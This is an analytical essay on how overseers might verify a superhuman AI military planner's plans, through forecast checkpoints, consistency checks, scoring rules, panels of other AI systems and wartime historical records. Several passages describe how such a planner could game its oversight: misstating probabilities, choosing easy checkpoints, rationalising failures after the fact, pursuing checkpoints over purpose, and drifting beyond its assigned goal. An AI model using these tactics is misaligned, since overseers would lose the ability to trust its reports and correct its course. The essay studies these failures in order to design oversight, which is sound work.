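The planner could defend itself in two ways. It might have learned something besides the loss of the bridge, in which case 0.90 could be a sound estimate, but not the one it had held all along. Or the attack on the bridge might have been a feint, meant to draw in enemy troops. That would explain the numbers, but the planner would have had to record the attack as a feint beforehand. The orders were to take the bridge, and soldiers fight differently when they are supposed to keep what they capture.

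*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks (2023)* proposed checks like this for cases where nobody can judge a model's answer directly. Its forecasting tests included checking whether the probabilities of an event happening and not happening add up to one, and whether conditional probabilities satisfy Bayes' rule. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) built a larger set of checks, which also covers conditional forecasts.

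In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tried something close to the branch check on seven current models. In one kind of problem, a model read an inspection log that pointed to one of three faults. In separate conversations, it then gave the overall probability of some event, the probability of each fault, and the probability of the event given each fault. The event's probabilities given each fault, weighted by the probability of that fault, should sum to its overall probability. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the sum was within 2 percentage points of the overall probability on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

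In every model, answers with a large gap between the overall figure and the sum of the pieces were less accurate, with average errors 2.2 to 4.8 times those of the consistent answers. The gap is therefore a useful warning even when nobody knows the right answer, but it doesn't show where the mistake is. The overall figure tended to be the worse estimate for Gemini, and the sum of the pieces tended to be worse for Haiku and DeepSeek.

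An overseer who borrowed the method would also have to keep the conversations separate, because a planner that can see its earlier answers can make the numbers match. Even then, the planner's forecasts could be consistent but wrong. If the true chance of success was 0.40 from the start, a set of branches averaging 0.80 would still pass.

### When something other than the plan was wrong

The planner may reply that the plan was fine and a truck convoy arrived late. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, Pierre Duhem argued that physicists face the same problem. They never test one hypothesis alone, because they need a whole group of assumptions to derive a prediction and read the instruments. When the prediction fails, at least one member of the group is wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which. Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles implied, together with other assumptions,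 that light travels faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water. Duhem thought this result condemned the system as a whole, and that physicists could have kept the projectiles and changed another assumption.

Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient without taking the body apart the way a watchmaker takes apart a watch. The overseer of the invented operation is in much the same position, because the forecast about the bridge depended on the count of defenders, the state of the roads, the weather and the convoy, and any of these might explain why it was wrong.

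This objection is right about blame, but it weakens the forecast less than it seems to. When the planner gave the force a 0.05 or 0.30 chance of missing the bridge, it was supposed to include the risk of late trucks. The chance of success therefore falls to 0.40 whichever assumption failed, unless the overseer learns that the cause was harmless. To support a claim that it was, the planner can do what the Newtonian did with the unknown planet and predict something else that must be true if the explanation is right. If only the convoy was at fault, the fuel log will show it, and the same battalion should take its next objective on time once it has trucks.

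Deciding what to do next is harder. An overseer who knows that the chance of success has dropped to 0.16 doesn't know whether to replace the route, the commander or the planner, and stopping might do more harm than going on. Duhem left such choices to "good sense," which can take a long time to settle a dispute. The French physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot patched the projectile theory of light for years before Foucault's result led him to give it up, though logic alone did not force him to. Duhem added that good sense requires an impartial judge, and that vanity makes physicists too indulgent toward their own systems. When a superhuman plan fails, the planner that made it is best able to diagnose the failure, and the overseer may be impartial but lacks the knowledge. The overseer's best option is probably to make the planner list its main assumptions before day 1, each with something an outsider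 could check.

### Good plans that look bad midway

Some good plans appear to be failing for a time. A force may give ground to draw the enemy away from a route, or accept heavy losses in the first week to avoid heavier ones later. Grant's Vicksburg campaign looked doomed to Sherman. An overseer who judged every plan by how it looked on day 10 would end up with cautious plans.

But the planner writes the forecasts in this test, and it can forecast setbacks as well as progress. Suppose it had forecast that on day 6 the enemy would still hold the bridge and would have moved guns there from the north, and had given this a probability of 0.85 if the operation was going to succeed and 0.40 if it was going to fail. If this happens, the estimated chance of success rises from 0.80 to 0.89. An observer at the bridge would see the same failed attack as before, but the overseer would now have reason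 to be more confident of success.

The same explanation deserves much less credit if the planner first gives it on day 7, because a planner with a failing plan could give it just as easily. This can be unfair to a planner that expected the bad week but didn't write it down, but the overseer can't distinguish it from one whose plan is failing. Secrecy is a better excuse, since a feint works only if few people know of it and a written forecast can leak. But the overseer doesn't have to circulate the forecast, and someone with the authority to approve the operation should know which of its attacks are feints.

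Other good changes respond to an opportunity that nobody foresaw. Admitting this does not count against the planner under this test, as long as the planner makes a forecast for the new course.

### Serving the forecast instead of the purpose

An overseer who judges a planner by its forecasts gives it an incentive to make them come true. The motto of Popper's lecture is Anthony Trollope's line about a Mr. Turnbull, who had predicted evil consequences and was now doing his best to bring them about. The planner has a similar reason to keep attacking the bridge it promised by day 6, and after it has lowered its forecast of success to 0.16, a failed operation would make it look accurate.

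The usual way to encourage honest forecasts is a *proper scoring rule*, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probabilities they believe. This works if the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models an expert whose prediction changes the outcome and shows that proper rules can reward the expert for manipulating that outcome. A simple class of other rules removed this incentive in the paper's model, which also included audits of the expert.

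Another difficulty arises when the forecasts determine what the force does. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with advisers who want a particular decision and can skew their forecasts to get it. A planner that favored the upstream crossing could understate every alternative's chance of success, and once the overseer had rejected them, nobody would find out whether those forecasts were right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that when the forecasts determine the choice, no proper scoring rule can strictly reward accuracy about the options not taken. One known solution, which *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) credits to Chen and colleagues, is for the decision maker to be willing to pick any of the options at random, but no commander would choose a brigade's attack that way to keep a planner's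 forecasts honest.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* also describes a more usable arrangement. The planner's reward depends mainly on the result, with a bonus for accurate forecasts that is too small to make a worse action worth taking. To set the bonus, the overseer must know the smallest difference in expected value between any two courses of action, which would be hard to estimate in a war. Still, it seems right that whoever trains or grades the planner should care much more about opening the route and limiting casualties than about whether the forecast dates were accurate.

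A planner can also protect its reputation by choosing easy checkpoints. If it has to file the probability of meeting each checkpoint both when the plan is working and when it is failing, the overseer can spot and refuse an event with a 0.99 chance either way. The overseer might accept only checkpoints that the planner is at least three times as likely to miss when the plan is failing as when it is working. Both original checkpoints would qualify, with ratios of 6 for the bridge and 3.5 for the reserve. The planner could still misstate the two probabilities, and the overseer could not detect that from one operation.

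Forecasters may also be careless when a forecast won't be checked for a long time. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) quotes a forecaster in the top 1 percent on CSET's platform who was predicting whether the US government would bring an antitrust case against a big technology company. If the answer was yes, the question could resolve soon and earn him many points. If it was no, the question would take years to resolve, and he expected not to care about his score by then. He stopped reporting his true probabilities. A planner whose checkpoints all fell after day 25 would have a similar freedom to misreport, since the overseer would have few decisions left to make by then.

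A checkpoint also becomes weaker evidence when the planner pursues it for its own sake. The probabilities of 0.95 and 0.70 for the bridge were estimated for a force that would fight for it only as hard as the purpose warranted. If the planner is going to take the bridge regardless of casualties, the force will probably hold it on day 6 whether the operation is succeeding or failing, and the likelihood ratio moves toward 1. The overseer can make this harder by adding a casualty limit to the forecast: "the force will hold the bridge by day 6 with no more than 100 casualties." The planner can still accept heavier losses to take the bridge, but it will then miss the checkpoint.

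## Judging a planner by its record and by other AI systems

Even if an overseer chooses the checkpoints carefully, the planner still supplies the probabilities, and one operation provides too little evidence to tell whether they are reliable. A long record could provide enough. If the planner had given several hundred events a 0.80 chance and about 80 percent of them had happened, an overseer would have grounds to believe its next 0.80 without following the reasoning behind it. So perhaps overseers should shift some effort from judging the plan to judging the planner.

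Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because trials showed that it works, although nobody fully knows how. An overseer who refused to act on a plan without understanding it would be limited to plans a good staff could follow, and would lose most of the benefit of a superhuman planner. Sherman expected Grant's march on Vicksburg to fail but did his part anyway because he knew and trusted Grant.

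### Why Hill and Blair give up on explanations

Hill and Blair make the fullest military case for this view. They expect advanced AI to plan better than people, partly because it can find faint patterns across millions of past wargames and sensor reports, and can learn by playing against itself without human examples. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned this way and became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go within hours. Such training rewards winning, whether or not people can follow the ideas behind it. Commanders understand a plan through familiar principles, historical analogies and clear chains of cause and effect, so Hill and Blair expect the most creative plans to be the hardest to understand.

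Their Vicksburg example fits this conclusion less well than AlphaGo's Move 37 does, because Sherman understood Grant's proposal and thought it was a bad one. People will probably understand some superhuman plans too and still doubt that they would work.

Hill and Blair don't think better explanations would help. They compare an AI's account of its own decision to a parent's story about Santa Claus, which is false but satisfies the child. Even if the account were accurate, a commander under time pressure might be unable to tell it from an invented one. Training officers to be more skeptical can also slow decisions. Hill and Blair cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment study of a simulated Taiwan crisis, in which leaders slowed down to question the AI's logic. A commander must therefore either act on advice nobody can explain or reject it and risk losing to an enemy who acts on such advice.

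### Two practices from the artillery

Their solution is to place two automatic checks between the AI and the commander, both modeled on field artillery.

Before an artillery battery fires, its crew makes two independent calculations of the direction and elevation needed to hit the target. It fires only if the results match within a set tolerance. Hill and Blair describe a similar check for AI, which they call calibration by consensus. Several independently developed systems, perhaps with different algorithms or training data, would work on the same problem, and a commander could have some confidence in a plan on which they converged.

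Calibration by disagreement comes from how artillery crews adjust their fire. Gunners expect their first rounds to miss, so an observer reports where each one landed and the gunners correct their aim until they are confident enough to fire for effect. Hill and Blair would similarly treat conflicting advice from the AI systems as a symptom of hidden bias or bad data, and people would step in to find the cause. They argue that without such checks, people supervising fast AI systems will either approve everything or slow the systems down to human speed.

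The two artillery practices catch different mistakes. Comparing calculations catches arithmetic errors, but if the observer reported the wrong hilltop, both calculations will match and the shells will still miss the target. Adjustment catches that mistake because somebody watches where the shells land. When two AI systems disagree, the overseer learns how far apart they are but not how far either is from the truth. A missed checkpoint is a campaign's closest equivalent to seeing where a shell lands.

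### Applying the checks to a change of course

On day 10 of the invented operation, with both checkpoints missed, the planner proposes crossing upstream. The overseer gives five other AI systems the current facts and asks each what the force should do, leaving out the planner's new orders and explanation so that the five can't simply endorse them. If four of them also choose the upstream crossing, the change was probably a reasonable response to the facts, whether or not the planner foresaw the need for it.

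The overseer can then test whether the systems would have forecast the setback by giving them only what the staff knew before day 1 and asking how likely the force was to hold the bridge by day 6. People are bad at this exercise because they can't forget what happened next. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, developers of forecasting bots do it routinely by wiping a bot's memory, giving it a snapshot of past data and rerunning the question as often as they like.

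If the five systems put the chance of keeping the bridge near 0.90, as the planner did, its loss was surprising given the available evidence. A planner that now says it expected the loss would have to identify information that it had and the others lacked. If they put the chance near 0.50, the planner either missed a risk that other systems identified or didn't report it. Collecting all six forecasts before day 1 would be simpler still.

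### How well AI systems forecast

These checks work only if the outside systems forecast well, and the best ones now do. On September 5, 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, for the first time, and another came second. Metaculus's own bot had finished 37th in the summer 2025 contest, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. One man in Texas built the winning system. He told reporters he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, so an army could afford dozens of such systems for second opinions.

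*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found a statistical tie between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question on a score that compares the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. That gap is like one team giving a probability of 0.702 and the other 0.700. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points, which is more like 0.86 against 0.70. Individually, though, four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

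Questions in these contests cover things like Tesla's quarterly deliveries or the price of crude oil, and they resolve within months. Some contests also let forecasters use other people's estimates. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, replying for the superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, objected that an AI anchored to market prices will move whenever the market moves. *The Copier Line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. An overseer of a military plan has no such price for whether an enemy reserve will move east by day 10.

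Almost all the forecasts in a plan also depend on what the force does. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such "if we do X" questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there expect gradual improvement and think the systems are still behind the top superforecasters. The tie with professionals therefore probably overstates how well a panel of today's systems would judge a plan.

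### How often AI systems make the same mistake

Five good forecasters provide more evidence than one only if they make different mistakes. Suppose the overseer initially thinks the upstream crossing is as likely to be sound as unsound. Each outside system endorses a sound change 80 percent of the time and an unsound one 40 percent of the time, so one endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 2. All five endorse the crossing. The table shows how strong this evidence is if the five sometimes act as a single system and all give the same answer.

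| How often the five give one shared answer (invented) | Likelihood ratio of five endorsements | Chance that the change is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 32 | 0.97 |
| One time in ten | 7.6 | 0.88 |
| Half the time | 2.7 | 0.73 |
| Always | 2 | 0.67 |

Even a small overlap in errors removes most of the benefit of consulting several AI systems, and real systems' errors overlap a lot. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models, now old, on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one set (33 percent expected by chance) and 42 percent on the other (13 percent expected by chance). Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. An army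 that bought the best system from each of five companies might therefore get a less independent panel than it expected.

Newer models show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. Wilson found something similar among the forecasting bots, where the ten best nearly matched the professionals but a team of all 274 trailed them by 12 points. Some bot builders already choose models for their differences as well as their quality. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a bot that includes Grok because its errors overlap less with those of the other models.

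The legal results give more support to calibration by disagreement. At least one of the 15 models had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, so in about nine out of ten cases where the majority was wrong, at least one model had dissented correctly. An overseer who looked into every dissent would have had a chance to catch those mistakes. But there would also be many dissents when the majority was right, and the vote doesn't show which dissents are correct.

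Models that agree on an answer other than the official one aren't always wrong, either. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, and on some of them the models agreed because the question was faulty. A panel that unanimously contradicts the staff may have found an error in the staff's map. But people and AI systems can also make the same mistake. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems that year. Some experts suspect that these misses are one large shared mistake, since AI's abilities tend to advance together.

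### Whether a weaker system can check a stronger one

If the planner is better than every other AI system, the systems judging it will tend to underrate it. Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers and compared the marks with the correct answers. Each judge underrated models stronger than itself, because it marked them wrong on questions where only they knew the answer. It also overrated weaker models, because it marked an answer right whenever it had made the same mistake.

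A panel of weaker systems would agree with the planner on ordinary moves and object to the brilliant ones, much as Go masters objected to Move 37. Plans that reached consensus would mostly be ones that weaker systems could have drawn up, and calibration by disagreement would send the brilliant plans to the commander. This is a serious problem for Hill and Blair, because they argue that the commander is the person least able to judge those plans.

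When the planner and the other systems disagree, the commander can still usefully find out what they disagree about. If the planner expects the river to fall by day 14 and the other systems don't, an engineer with a gauge can settle it. Weaker systems can also check parts of a plan they could never have designed. For example, they can check whether there is enough fuel or whether two units have orders to use the same road at the same hour. They are much less useful when the disagreement is about how the enemy will react.

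Most evidence on how well AI systems judge whole proposals, rather than single facts, concerns research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which one in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. Almost all the other models were near chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although those two were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

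Some of the failures would matter in a headquarters. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that answered the question in the prompt, despite instructions not to. A checking system with this bias might favor whichever change of course used the most words from the commander's intent.

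However, the test measures agreement with experts, who often disagreed among themselves. Before they discussed the proposals, two researchers' preferences matched only 53 percent of the time. A model that judged better than the experts would also score badly. Scoring the models by results would avoid this, but that is only partly possible for a choice between two river crossings, because the force will see what happens only at the crossing it uses.

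### From simulations and small operations to a large war

Herodotus tells how King Croesus of Lydia chose his advisers by their record. He sent messengers to several oracles to ask, on the hundredth day, what the king was doing at that moment, and he trusted the two whose answers he judged correct. Both then told him that if he attacked Persia he would destroy a great empire. He attacked, and as *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) recounts, the empire he destroyed was his own. Croesus had checked the oracles' record and got two of them to agree, but his test had little to do with the question he cared about.

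A superhuman planner's record would come mostly from simulations, because large wars are rare. Probasco and colleagues note that few combat models other than physics-based ones have been adequately validated. Winning ten thousand simulated campaigns therefore shows that a planner can beat the simulated enemy, but not necessarily a real one. Probasco and colleagues also warn that AI systems tend to fail when conditions differ from those they were trained on. In 2020, models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well stopped working when the pandemic changed people's habits. A war would change habits more, and the enemy would be trying to make the planner's predictions fail.

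Simulations do have one advantage over war, since people can rerun them. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a free strategy game, because researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. A military staff could likewise simulate day 10 a thousand times with the upstream crossing and a thousand times without it. This would test whether the planner's changes of course improve the outcome, which is the skill an overseer most needs to know about, but only against the simulated enemy.

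Small operations test a planner against a real enemy but produce few results. If eight of ten succeeded, that would match the planner's forecast of 0.80, but a planner whose plans succeed only 60 percent of the time would do at least that well about one time in six. The enemy also behaves differently when less is at stake. It may give up an outpost without committing its reserve, or save its best weapons for a larger war.

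Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, doubts that a record can justify trust in plans at all. He borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help find, and mysteries, which don't. Whether a vehicle is a tank is a puzzle, and a system's record at identifying tanks is a good reason to trust it. Enemy intent is a mystery, so he would instead judge how well the people and machines together adapt to the war. This seems too pessimistic about forecasts. Nobody can show that a 0.70 chance of the reserve moving was correct, but the Metaculus contests score hundreds of such probabilities, including ones about geopolitics. Pfaff's doubt is more justified for events with few close precedents, where there is little to score.

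An overseer could keep separate records for different kinds of forecast. Forecasts of fuel use, marching times and river levels depend on physics, so their accuracy should carry over fairly well from exercises to war. Forecasts of what the enemy will decide should be trusted much less until the planner has a record of forecasting this enemy's decisions in this war.

In the invented operation, suppose the planner's record makes the overseer 95 percent sure that its probabilities are sound in this war. If they are sound, the chance of missing both checkpoints was 0.05. Suppose it was 0.30 if they aren't. After the two misses, the overseer should still be 76 percent sure. If doubts about the simulations had put the starting figure at 80 percent, the same misses would reduce it to 40 percent. A good enough record can therefore preserve trust in the planner after both misses. It supports the plan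 less, because the probabilities that the overseer still trusts now give the operation a 0.16 chance of success.

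## The case against delegating plans nobody can check

Most commanders would want a different plan if theirs had a 0.16 chance of success. Some critics of AI planning think the commanders should have insisted on one before day 1. They argue that overseers who can't follow the reasoning behind a plan won't be able to tell adaptation from rationalization once the plan goes wrong, so they shouldn't run it at all.

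An overseer loses least by refusing the plan at the start, because by day 10 of the invented operation the force has taken 150 casualties and shown the enemy where it wants to cross. The overseer's safeguards also depend largely on the planner's own estimates, and if the planner misjudges this enemy, those estimates will probably all be wrong together.

### Command as judgment and responsibility

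Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, object to AI taking over command as well as to the quality of its plans. US Army doctrine distinguishes the art of command, which includes judgment, experience and the ability to lead people under stress, from the science of control, which covers the procedures and information systems that support command. Wilcox and Metcalf think AI can assist with the science but can't take over the art, because a commander orders violence and has to answer for the resulting deaths.

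In one invented crisis, an AI system that has been right all week reports a drone swarm over the Baltics with 98.7 percent confidence and urges a lieutenant colonel to open fire. She asks for a ground unit to look, but jamming has cut off the sector, and she has 60 seconds to decide. A campaign planner would rarely impose such a short deadline, but an overseer with a whole day to decide could still be in her position, with a good record to go on and no way to check whether this case resembles the earlier ones.

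Mission command depends on mutual trust and shared understanding, and Wilcox and Metcalf take up a hard question from the historian Lawrence Freedman about what happens when a subordinate's initiative in effect replaces the assigned goal with a new one. In the invented operation, the planner might send the force across upstream to reach the supply route, then call for taking a hill that overlooks the crossing. Holding the hill requires artillery from a neighboring brigade. By day 20 most of the force is defending the hill, although nobody decided that it mattered more than the convoys.

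Each request served the one before it, and the limits in a well-written statement of intent might not stop the drift until day 30 or the 400th casualty. Human generals drift like this too, but a superior who understands the campaign can ask what the hill has to do with the route. A superhuman planner might have an excellent answer, but the overseer couldn't tell it from a poor one.

### The intuition an overseer would need

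An experienced officer may sense that a plan has gone wrong before being able to say why. Clausewitz called this ability *coup d'œil*, the commander's quick grasp of a confused situation. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that officers develop it by making decisions themselves, and that AI takes away this practice as officers get used to deferring to it. When a whole force uses similar AI systems, it also loses the variety of viewpoints that might expose a deception those systems miss.

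Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also worry about political choices that designers build into a system, where commanders can't see them. If a system is designed to accept ten more casualties to save a day, its designers have made a decision that belongs to a government, and the officer who approves the plan may not know about it.

Intuition would be an unreliable check on a superhuman plan even if officers kept it. Sherman had plenty, and he was wrong about Vicksburg. Losing intuition probably matters more after an overseer halts a plan, because someone then has to draw up another. A staff that hasn't planned a campaign by itself for five years will do it badly, and an overseer who knows this will hesitate to halt the machine's plan.

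Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want commanders to record their reasoning in writing, staffs to practice challenging AI advice, and headquarters to keep a fallback that works without computers. They don't call for refusal. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, similarly recommends planning exercises with compulsory time for reflection. Such training would preserve a staff that could take over, but it wouldn't make the superhuman plan easier to check.

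### What better models would change

Critics often combine three separate claims: that present models plan poorly, that people can't check the plans such models produce, and that commanders can't hand over responsibility even to a reliable planner. Better models would overturn only the first claim.

Wilcox and Metcalf rely partly on that claim. Their evidence comes from two exercises in July 2025 with a system running OpenAI's GPT-4o, now long outdated, and they call it anecdotal. In one, an Army War College wargame, a team deferred to a flawed AI recommendation. In the other, student strategists had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack, and neither they nor the AI brought up Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf use this second exercise to argue that generative AI, by its design, can't reason abductively, which they define as drawing inferences about a problem without precedent.

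This is weak evidence for a limit on what machines can do. The students also missed the connection between China and Taiwan, and few connections in world politics have more precedent, so the model can't have missed it for lack of data.

A result from October 2026 counts more directly against the claim. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) describes how an Anthropic model found the origin of numbers that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied for widely used encryption standards. An NSA employee had said they came from a joke phrase. The model instead tested whether a 1990s program had produced them with an ordinary random number generator, comparing 34 possible combinations with the published values. One generator fit, and running it backwards gave ten starting times, all real dates between May 1997 and April 1998.

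Inferring a hidden cause from odd traces is abductive reasoning, and people had failed at this problem for 25 years. War is harder, because a staff that guesses why the enemy reserve stayed put can't confirm the guess by running the enemy's decisions backwards, and the enemy may have planted the clues. So machines can reason abductively, but it is still unclear how well they do it against an opponent who is trying to fool them.

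Evidence on AI in military work is mixed. The best tool in the Air Force's DASH 3 experiment beat people at proposing courses of action, though one participant told Henley that some of the AI's outputs were "about 80% solutions." The US Naval War College tried AI analysis tools in Global 21, a wargame with over 700 participants. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, report that such tools can have trouble identifying which player decisions matter to the operation.

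A more direct comparison began on December 1 and runs until April 2027. MeriTalk's *Marine Corps’ New ‘Fight Club’ Pits Humans Against AI* (2026) describes a Marine Corps University tournament in which people fight an adaptive AI opponent in simulated carrier and drone battles. Only each player's five best scores per scenario count, so the final table will overstate how well the humans usually perform.

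Winning such a tournament wouldn't make an AI's plans easier to check, and a better planner may be harder to follow. People can sometimes check an answer they couldn't have found. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had organized a reward for finding the origin of the NSA's numbers, confirmed the model's solution, but a war plan offers no such proof. *IFPV* (2026) proposes testing AI-made plans in a simulator that models movement, weapon ranges and damage while an AI opponent tries to defeat them. This could expose a plan that fails against an obvious counterattack, even if nobody understands the plan. But the opponent is simulated, so the claim that people can't check such plans still holds, mainly for the parts that depend on the real enemy's choices.

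### Who answers for the plan

An army can always name an officer who is responsible for a plan. But the person nominally in charge of an automated system may take the blame for a failure that they had little power to prevent. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes this danger with the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone," which compares that person to the front of a car absorbing the force of a crash.

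A commander who can't check a plan still decides whether to rely on it, how many losses to accept and when to stop. It seems fair to hold the commander responsible for those decisions, much as we would for a decision to rely on a weather forecast. But if a soldier died attacking a bridge, the commander couldn't tell the family why the attack was necessary, except that the planner had rated it highly. Wilcox and Metcalf want whoever briefs a plan to understand it and take responsibility for its consequences. They advise staffs to stop using AI whenever it starts to weaken that understanding, which would rule out a superhuman plan from the start.

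This standard could lead to more deaths. Suppose good evidence showed that the planner's operations lost a hundred fewer lives than the staff's. A commander who refused its plans would be accepting a hundred more deaths so as to be able to explain the rest. Responsibility is therefore a strong reason to set limits and name the person who sets them, but a weaker reason to reject a planner that has proved reliable. Critics can reply that no planner has proved reliable in a large war.

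### If the enemy delegates

A military that refuses to delegate could lose to an enemy that does, as Hill and Blair warn. The US Department of War (2026) took a similar position in January, telling its leaders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." It ordered work on AI agents for tasks from campaign planning to strikes, and listed testing and certification rules among the possible obstacles to remove.

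Armies that are losing people are even less likely to be swayed by objections of principle. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week, and that such losses are pushing Ukraine toward autonomous weapons. Replacing staff officers with a campaign planner would take few people out of the line of fire, so the planner's advantage would have to come from better or faster plans.

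Competition can lower the confidence an overseer needs in a planner without providing any evidence that the planner is reliable. Suppose, using invented figures, that the staff's own plan has a 0.60 chance of success, while the planner's has a 0.80 chance if its probabilities are sound and 0.30 if they aren't. An overseer who cared only about success should choose the planner's plan when at least 60 percent sure that the planner's probabilities are sound. If the enemy then adopts an AI planner and the staff plan's chance falls to 0.45 while the other two figures stay the same, the overseer needs to be only 30 percent sure.

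Skeptics also doubt that the enemy would gain so much. Lindsay (2023) argues that commercial AI succeeds under institutional conditions that war may not provide, and that uncertainty tends to frustrate ambitious military automation. He wrote before current models existed, but his point about war doesn't depend on them. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?* warns that faster, more connected command systems can raise the risk of miscalculation in a crisis. Both sides could delegate out of fear of each other and end up less safe.

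The American push to adopt AI quickly might also undermine the case for trusting a planner's record. The Department of War wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release, so a headquarters might replace its planner before the planner has much of a record. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the department for measuring success by how quickly it adopts technology instead of by reliability. This criticism is somewhat unfair, since the department also ordered measures of AI's effect on missions.

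If the skeptics are wrong about what the enemy gains by delegating, though, an army that refused to delegate might find out only by losing. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, which is about AI in targeting, offers a better answer than outright refusal. It accepts that present oversight can't keep up with machine speed and urges allied governments to agree now on which judgments people must continue to make.

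### Human plans that superiors can't follow

Superiors often approve plans they don't fully understand, and no general can explain every hunch. If opacity were reason enough to refuse a plan, armies would have to refuse many plans made by humans.

Skeptics answer that officers know a good deal about how other officers fail. A superior can notice that a general is exhausted, vain or protecting a friend, and can question him until the story breaks down. The general may also lose his career, and perhaps his life, if an attack fails, and software faces nothing comparable. A general with a blind spot may lose one campaign, but copies of the same planner could bring the same blind spot to every headquarters at once. Human plans are not transparent either, and a planner with a long record might still be the better choice. But Sherman's trust in Grant rested on knowing him personally, so it is a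 poor precedent for trusting a machine.

### Short steps that a force can take back

Overseers could also delegate less at a time, so that nobody would need to understand the planner's whole design. The planner might control the force for two days, within limits that would let the force withdraw, and the overseers would judge the results before allowing another two. For example, a company could test the upstream ford and return by morning.

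Skeptics reply that short-term results can mislead. Gallitelli (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* that American units in Vietnam inflated their counts of enemy dead to please their superiors, and that only 2 percent of American commanders in a later study considered the count an effective measure of success. *WARBENCH* (2026) warns that AI systems trained purely to maximize enemy casualties or captured ground could repeat such mistakes. A planner judged every two days would have reason to favor actions that show results within that time.

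Approving each step may also give the overseer less control than it seems to. E-International Relations' *AI Enabled Decisions* (2022) points out that a military decision comes at the end of a process, and that an AI system involved earlier in that process has already shaped the decision. An overseer who approves fifteen steps may never see the alternatives that the planner dropped before the first step.

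Few steps in war are fully reversible. A withdrawal doesn't bring back the dead or restore surprise. Even if a force acted in two-day steps and had a 97 percent chance of being able to withdraw after each one, independently of the others, it would have a 37 percent chance of getting stuck at least once in 30 days. Some of the best plans can't be divided into short, reversible steps. Grant's march on Vicksburg took his army between two enemy forces, and he could hardly have done that two days at a time with a safe way back.

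The restriction would still be useful for patrols, fuel deliveries and small probes, where a bad result does little harm and shows up quickly. But once a brigade crosses the river, it may be unable to withdraw by the time the overseer can judge the result.

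## What wartime records show about claims that all went to plan

Once a brigade is committed across a river, the overseer depends heavily on the planner's account of what the crossing was for. Historians can check similar accounts from human commanders against plans, letters and diaries written before anyone knew the outcome. An overseer could do the same with the forecasts and branches that the planner filed before day 1. If historians couldn't use such records to tell adaptation from later redescription in battles they have studied for decades, there would be little point in demanding similar records from a machine.

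Bernard Montgomery in Normandy, Erich von Falkenhayn at Verdun and Ulysses Grant at Vicksburg all wrote afterwards that they had in mind from early on the course they took. Enough wartime records survive to test each claim at least in part.

### Montgomery and Caen

Montgomery commanded the Allied ground forces in Normandy from the landings of June 6, 1944, until the end of August. In *Operations in North-West Europe from 6th June, 1944, to 5th May, 1945* (1946), he wrote that he had planned to threaten a breakout in the east, near Caen. The threat would draw the main German reserves there and hold them while the American armies broke out in the west, pivoted on Caen and swept round to the Seine. He wrote that he had given his generals this plan on April 7, 1944, and that the summer's operations developed "exactly as planned."

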